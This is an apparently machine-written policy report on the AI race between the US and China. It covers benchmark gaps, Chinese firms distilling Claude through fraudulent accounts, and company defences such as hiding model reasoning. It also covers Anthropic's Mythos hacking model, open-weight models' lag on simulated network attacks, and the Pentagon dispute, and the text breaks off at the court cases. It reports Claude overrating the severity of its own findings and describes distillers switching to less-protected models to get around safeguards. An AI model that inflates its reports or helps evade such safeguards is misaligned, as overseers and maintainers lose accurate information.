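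The nine points therefore probably represent a weakness that Chinese models already had and the old tests had missed. If so, the narrowing in the summer was also smaller than it looked. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) defends the new tests on similar grounds, arguing that a model's ability to finish long, complex jobs now matters more than its ability to answer questions. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports a similar result from SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking, which in November gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 74 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.

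It is too early to say whether the remaining six points are the start of a longer trend. Moonshot has not released a stronger model since October, and the difference could shrink again when it does. Tom's Hardware speculates that shortages of compute and new American defences against distillation could widen the gap between future models to nine months.

The newest measurement avoids the problem of changing tests by scoring models from different years on one fixed scale, the first version of Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is built much like the ECI. The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses it to count the days between the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open model's weights at that level. The gap was 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

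On this scale, the best Chinese models have been arriving sooner after their American equivalents. But counting only to a model's release day gives its smallest gap, because the gap grows every day after that. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337, and Fable 5.2 had raised the American record to 368.

Chinese models have ranked first in particular skills, as Kimi K3 did in web design, but none has overtaken the best American model on the ECI, the Intelligence Index or LiveBench. American developers have kept their lead since 2023 by replacing their best models before rivals could pass them. No single model has stayed ahead for nearly that long. GPT-4 took Chinese developers the longest to match, and they did it in 14 months.

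## Distillation of American models, and what follows if America slows down

One reason Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with far less compute is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies sell access to their models, so a follower can use answers from the best model on the market to improve its own. The follower's speed then depends partly on the leader's, which affects whether the United States could slow AI development for safety without losing its lead.

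### Why distillation is cheap

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used "distillation" to mean training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible answer. Outsiders usually see only the text a commercial model produces. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term is now used more loosely for collecting that text and training another model to predict it.

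Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil other developers' models covertly and against the owner's terms.

A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it relies increasingly on reinforcement learning. If its model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, the company pays for about a hundred attempts to get one correct solution. It then learns mainly that this attempt worked, and little about which steps were good. A follower can buy a correct solution from the stronger model, often for the price of a single answer, and its own model can learn from every word. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half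 of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The follower therefore avoids a growing share of the leader's costs.

DeepSeek tested distillation by training a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The stronger model was DeepSeek's own, so the experiment shows that distillation can work well, but not how much Chinese developers gain from American models' answers. A small model also has more to gain from a much stronger one than a large Chinese model has from an American model that is a few months ahead.

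### The evidence of large-scale use

Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and a reply. The figures it published seven months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), are more than ten times as large.

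| Anthropic's report | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
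| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million messages, consistent with the more than 180 million in five months that Hindustan Times reports. Most came from Alibaba's campaign, which grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. The average for May to July was about 1.6 million a day, and the peak was nearly 3 million.

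Chinese companies can also switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, cautions that nobody has independently verified such counts. The counts also include cases where Claude assisted the Chinese developers' engineers rather than supplying training data. Alibaba used it to help build its tools for reinforcement learning, and Zhipu used it to grade other models' answers.

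Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese army, had asked for an analysis of surveillance data on one person. The request went to an American company without the customer's knowledge, so China's reliance on American models can expose some of its secrets.

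Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger accusation on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

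The agencies inferred that distillation was central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak support, because a company can use something heavily without depending on it. Some of their details are also confusing. They say DeepSeek used four Claude models to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the four, so they may mean later versions. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, and American export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for part of that time. Data from Fable 5 could have improved the last stage of Kimi K3's training, but it can hardly have shaped the whole model.

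Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's (2026) *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The article said the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had responded similarly to the accusations about Kimi K3, according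 to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils. The second argument does not address the American companies' complaint that Chinese companies distilled their models without permission.

Anthropic's counts and other evidence together make it very likely that several leading Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and some occasionally identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This misidentification alone proves little, since text from both chatbots is now common on the internet and a model can pick it up by accident. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by a writer who visited most of the leading Chinese developers, objects to blaming the whole country for what some of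 its companies do.

### Defences and theft

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models, and use software to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic can also ask suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it charges for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts but now succeed in under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

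Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost the company about 5–7% of its revenue. The reduction is hard to verify because Anthropic can't count harvesting that it fails to detect. The company also expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards, but Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having trouble with them.

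One company's defences can also push distillers towards another company. Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected. American companies therefore have a reason to coordinate their defences.

Hiding a model's reasoning is least effective for programming, because customers must receive the finished code and usually see the steps the model took, and developers can test whether the code works. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have learned the most from American models in programming, where their own models also come closest to matching the American ones.

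The US government has done less than the companies. In April 2026 it promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren expects such steps to achieve little, because distillers use a profitable grey market that also sells American AI to Chinese students, professors and programmers (*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Uren thinks penalties for particular companies would deter distillers better. The Commerce Department had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

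A rival can also steal a model outright. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Mahmood described Chinese companies and state-backed agents as increasingly aggressive, and listed espionage and economic theft alongside distillation. A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the whole model at once and can run it on suitable chips, while distillation takes longer and usually produces a weaker copy.

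A rival that stole a model's weights would still need the company's training methods to build the next model. Spies or departing employees could pass those on, much as Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists information about plutonium as well as the design of a bomb. Theft is also the one channel that stays open when a company keeps a model to itself, because distillation requires access to a working model, which the company can refuse to sell.

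### How far behind China would be on its own

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It calls the benefit of following "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Drafting includes distillation and theft, but much of it is legal. A company that waits a few months can use methods that others have shown to work, and can buy practice tasks and specialised data for a fraction of what the first buyers paid.

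The estimate builds on the Institute for Progress's calculation that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself put American developers 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation halves China's lag to 6.5 months. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's slightly larger measured gap of seven months and suspects that drafting as a whole is worth a little more than 6.5 months.

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. Suppose that every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and a leader with R times as much compute should be ahead by

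lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) gave an earlier, lower estimate of the ratio, putting total American compute at about ten times China's. By this formula, a tenfold ratio would give America a lead of 10.8 months without distillation, and distillation would need to explain only about four months of catching up. The article equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so the value of each doubling is also uncertain.

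The 6.5 months attributed to distillation are also uncertain. The Institute for Progress based this figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which small models learned from a much stronger one. It is hard to tell from such experiments how much a large model gains from a rival that is only slightly better. Hindustan Times reported that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft independently suggested that the gap could almost double without distillation, but that he started from a gap of three to six months.

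Beren (2026) thinks in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that such estimates are too high. On this view, outputs from a frontier model give a Chinese model a useful head start in reasoning, but distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress, and losing access to those outputs would not slow Chinese developers much.

If Beren is right, Chinese companies must be making up for their shortage of compute by getting more out of each chip than American companies do. They have reason to try, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. DeepSeek has found important ways to save compute, and over half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work in the United States.

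ChinaTalk doubts this is enough. Companies with more compute can test more ideas, so they should find at least as many improvements as companies with less. Test scores cannot settle the question, because a model improved through its developer's own research may score the same as one improved through distillation.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may provide better evidence. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because a company that relies on it can keep gaining on the leader but will struggle to overtake it. Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This suggests that distillation helps even a company with plenty of money and talent, though it doesn't show how many months of development it saves.

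The new defences could provide another test, but they came only weeks before the November rule on renting chips abroad, so if Chinese progress slows in 2027, either or both could be the cause. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the defences should mainly affect post-training, the later stage when developers improve a model at particular tasks, while the rule should mainly affect the large initial training runs. Slower updates to existing models would therefore suggest that distillation had been important, while long waits for new models would suggest that the shortage of chips was responsible.

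### Whether the United States could slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not stop training models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes three parts of the plan: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global arrangement. Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits the second part, because Chinese projects will overtake democracies that slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore also wants the lead to be as large as possible.

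Others treat the same lead as a reason not to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Trump has opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

Both arguments assume that China would keep its present speed whatever American companies did. ChinaTalk questions this assumption, first by considering a proposal in which American companies keep building models at the same rate but hold each one back for an extra six months of safety testing. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, they would lose about six months of new models, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change.

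Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January 2027, and Chinese developers normally match such a model seven months after its release.

| | Chinese developers match it | American lead, counted from completion | Gap the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released immediately | 1 August 2027 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Released on 1 July, and the delay costs China its six months of drafting | 1 February 2028 | 13 months | 7 months |
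| Released on 1 July, and China gains nothing from drafting | 1 August 2027 | 7 months | 1 month |

In both cases of delay, the American lead is at least as long as before, because American researchers never stopped working. The risk is that people will judge the race by released models. If China gains nothing from drafting, it would seem to have almost caught up, and a government that watched only public rankings might abandon the safety tests for no good reason. The measured lead already depends on whether unreleased models are counted. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies hide about two months of their lead by holding models back, and its main figure does not seem to include those months.

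The policy would still have drawbacks. American companies would earn nothing from each model for six more months, and they would have to protect it from thieves for longer.

A real slowdown is riskier. A government could limit how much compute companies use for development, or how far they let AI automate AI research. ChinaTalk predicts that such limits would use up part of the American lead but not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute causes less delay than one might expect. By the formula above, halving American compute would set the US back 3.25 months. If drafting still saved China 6.5 months, the American lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25, and a cut of three-quarters would eliminate it. But China would gain less from drafting as it got closer, because there would be less left to copy, so the remaining lead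 should be somewhat larger. These estimates assume a single cut. If American compute stopped growing while China's continued to grow, the loss would increase every month.

If American development stopped completely and China's continued, Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models and would draw level after about seven months. They would then have nobody to follow. On ChinaTalk's figures, their own work would have taken 13 or 14 months to reach that level, so they might make little progress until then, although they could move ahead sooner if their improved models helped them with research. Hindustan Times compares such a follower to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. Dependence on American models might delay China in moving ahead, but China could still erase the American lead. That would be a serious loss for a country that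 wants superiority and a smaller one for a country that only wants to avoid falling behind.

By the same figures, if defences against distillation worked perfectly, China would need 13 or 14 months to draw level instead of seven, roughly doubling the time Amodei wants for safety work. But the defences would also force Chinese companies to learn to work without American models, as ByteDance has chosen to do. Some Chinese executives already believe that distillation condemns their country to permanent second place. China might then be further behind at first but less affected by an American slowdown later, much as critics of the chip controls fear that the controls will help Huawei in the long run.

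Astral Codex Ten argued that safety rules would cause too short a delay to decide the contest with China. It also described a Chinese plan to accept having models one or two years behind America's and to win by using AI more widely, for example in factories and weapons. If that is China's plan, slower progress in American laboratories would give Chinese industry more time to put existing models to use, even if Chinese developers slowed down too. The advantage to China would depend on how quickly American firms did the same.

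Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough to persuade Washington to slow down. People there told Qian that the United States needed stricter controls first, so that it could get further ahead and feel safe slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed in test after test for a year, yet people still said that China was catching up, often citing its electricity supply, its engineers or its use of AI in industry. Qian thinks many of these fears are misinformed, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

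Qian's evidence is a set of conversations. A government may also have good reasons to keep its threshold vague, since if it published a number, China would know how close it had to get to stop an American slowdown. But Amodei's argument can only justify a slowdown if someone is willing to decide how many months of the lead to give up.

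## Claude Mythos and a lead in hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 40 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before criminals and hostile states had anything similar. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills. Project Glasswing is therefore a good test of how useful a lead of a few months is for defence.

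### How far ahead Mythos was

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these skills separately. To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, was about 3 months ahead.

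The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At that rate, a model seven months ahead could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so they may have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. Its clearer advantage was raising fewer false alarms, which saves a lot of work for the people who check its findings.

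### How soon OpenAI caught up

AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

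| Model | Results published (2026) | Full attacks in 10 runs | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May | 2, later 3 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | not given |
| Best American models | July | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 | 17 |
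| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 0 | 11 |

GPT-5.5 nearly matched the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks, but Anthropic had given its partners a newer version that was well ahead of GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not beat the newer version until the summer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, on important benchmarks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones.

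Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore lasted about three months at most, half the shortest time Anthropic had expected. Copying can hardly explain how quickly OpenAI caught up, because it released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI must already have been working towards the same abilities, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have prevented that.

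OpenAI also restricted the hacking abilities of its public models, so criminals did not immediately gain access to these abilities when a second American company developed them. Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers cannot monitor or ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

### Open-weight models

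In July 2026 AISI published its first public measurement of open-weight models' lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit on how much text it could process.

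GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

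The upper figure describes the best open-weight model. V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time, so V4 Pro's gap there was larger.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. Someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times on a network for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if the model kept getting stuck at the same point. Low prices matter more for easier attacks, which a criminal could now attempt against many more targets.

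AISI gave more weight to the narrow tasks than to the networks because it had only a few networks. The networks also had no human defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier targets than a well-run company's network. AISI had not tuned the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly.

The study's most important limit is its timing, because the open-weight models had caught up only with closed models released in February or earlier, before the jump in April. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

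Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested in July, had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, less than four months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. But its average of 17 steps was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a benchmark of exploit writing, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 reached the benchmark's highest level on none of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on an average of 20. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 but no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set of problems.

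Moonshot then chose to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, presented in October, by removing data about hacking from the training material. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still did better than Kimi K3. Moonshot said it did not want its open-weight models to push the frontier of hacking ability further. Such restraint can lengthen an American lead without American action, but only if every leading open-weight developer does the same. Other people can also train a published model further, which might restore the ability.

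Closed models improved faster than this in the autumn. On 1 December AISI reported results for a harder simulated network with automated security software and no attack path planted by its designers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at typical costs of $429 and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network still had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

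The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now puts the open-weight gap at four to six months and expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. The NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, but it does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

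### Using the gap to prepare

AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. Because those flaws stay repaired, defenders could keep the benefit of a short lead after it ends.

After someone finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers, who then have to write a patch. Users are exposed until they install it. Attackers need only one useful flaw that has not gone through all these steps. Each new model can also find flaws that the last one missed, which gives defenders more to repair and another few months to do it.

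Restricting a model helps keep it from attackers, but also keeps it from most defenders. In late April the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, citing national security, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios describes. Anthropic later gave more organisations access and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. The government soon forced it to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily.

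Some of the chosen defenders made good use of their head start. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies had paid staff repairing their own code. Work went much more slowly on open-source software, which much of the internet also runs on and which often depends on volunteers.

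### Whether repair kept up

Anthropic publishes a dashboard with totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and a ledger that lists individual findings and their status. The May figures come from the dashboard as quoted on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and a review of the ledger.

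| | 22 May 2026 | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers (dashboard) | 1,596 | not given | 5,087 |
| Patched (dashboard) | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched (dashboard) | 1,499 | not given | 4,458 |
| Marked fixed (ledger) | not given | 202 | 217 |

The lowest count of repairs comes from the ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of reported flaws were therefore recorded as fixed. The dashboard counts 629 fixes, or about 12%. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger.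 The dashboard's figure is therefore the better measure of repair.

The apparent trend also depends on which record is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 15 fixes added to the ledger since September as evidence that repairs had almost stopped. The dashboard shows 208 new patches over the same period. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic has its own reasons to present the project as a success, but both used Anthropic's numbers.

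Even by the dashboard's figures, maintainers fell further behind. Between May and November, they patched about 100 findings a month while Anthropic reported more than 600, and the number of unpatched findings tripled. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, compared with a preparation time of four to seven months.

Some of the backlog is false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, assessed 34 reports and decided that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Maintainers have also had only weeks to deal with many of the reports, and some had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. Reports are also delayed before they reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by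 November, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376.

Fixes to open-source software therefore lagged behind the spread of hacking ability. OpenAI had caught up by July, and open-weight models were only months behind, while most of the flaws Anthropic had reported remained unfixed. The partners' own products may be in much better condition, but the partners rarely publish what they find and fix, so outsiders cannot calculate their repair rate.

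Attackers have so far exploited few of these flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them, or 0.45%. If the same share applied to the 4,458 unpatched findings, attackers would exploit about 20 of them. It is hard to know which 20 to repair first, because Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide. Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as serious or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same findings those ratings.

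The low share is also weak evidence about the future. Many of the published flaws already had patches, which made them less useful to attackers, and criminals did not yet have an unrestricted model as good as Mythos Preview. As such models spread, attackers may find it worthwhile to exploit flaws they previously ignored.

Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadline because it expects others to find the same flaws sooner. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The shorter deadline and the NCSC's advice that organisations install patches within hours both require faster work from people who are already behind.

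Another approach is to make fewer flaws reachable. In October Anthropic argued that hunting for flaws one at a time scales poorly, and that developers should expose less code to strangers, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. After Anthropic reported such a problem to the developers of OpenSSH, a program for remote access, they put about 20% of its code out of reach of users who had not logged in. That protects against flaws in this code that no model has found yet, so it should remain useful when attackers have better models.

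## How companies, staff and customers responded to the US government's AI strategy

The US government paid for the atomic bomb and the first stealth aircraft, kept the work secret and was the only customer. Private companies build American AI and sell it to businesses and consumers around the world as well as to the Pentagon. Staying ahead in AI therefore depends partly on people the government does not command. Engineers and managers can refuse military work, and customers can buy from someone else.

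The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, draws on the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin to distinguish closed innovation, which governments fund and keep from the public, from open innovation, which commercial firms drive. It argues that American leads from closed programmes lasted for decades, and that leads from open innovation will be short-lived. Stealth technology fits this pattern, but the atomic monopoly lasted only four years despite the secrecy. Closed programmes did reliably give the government control over who used the technology.

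### Google employees and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

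The protest changed Google's policy more than the Pentagon's. Other companies, including the defence software firm Palantir, took on the work, and Maven grew. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers eventually allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines would choose and attack targets on their own.

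That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do, and the one on autonomous killing by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after a raid in which the military had used Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive took an enquiry from Anthropic as disapproval and passed it on to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising concerns, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

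On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

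Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed the importance of using AI to defend democracies and listed the national security work Anthropic already did, whereas Google's protesters had objected to military work as such. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

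More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because several American companies had models of similar quality. Its position would have been weaker if one company had been far ahead, as Anthropic briefly was in April. That month, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, the model it was sharing through Project Glasswing. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

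### The court cases

The Pentagon issued one designation under a defence statute and another under a law covering purchasing across the federal government. Anthropic's challenges therefore went to two different courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The dates below come from the California court's order and the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

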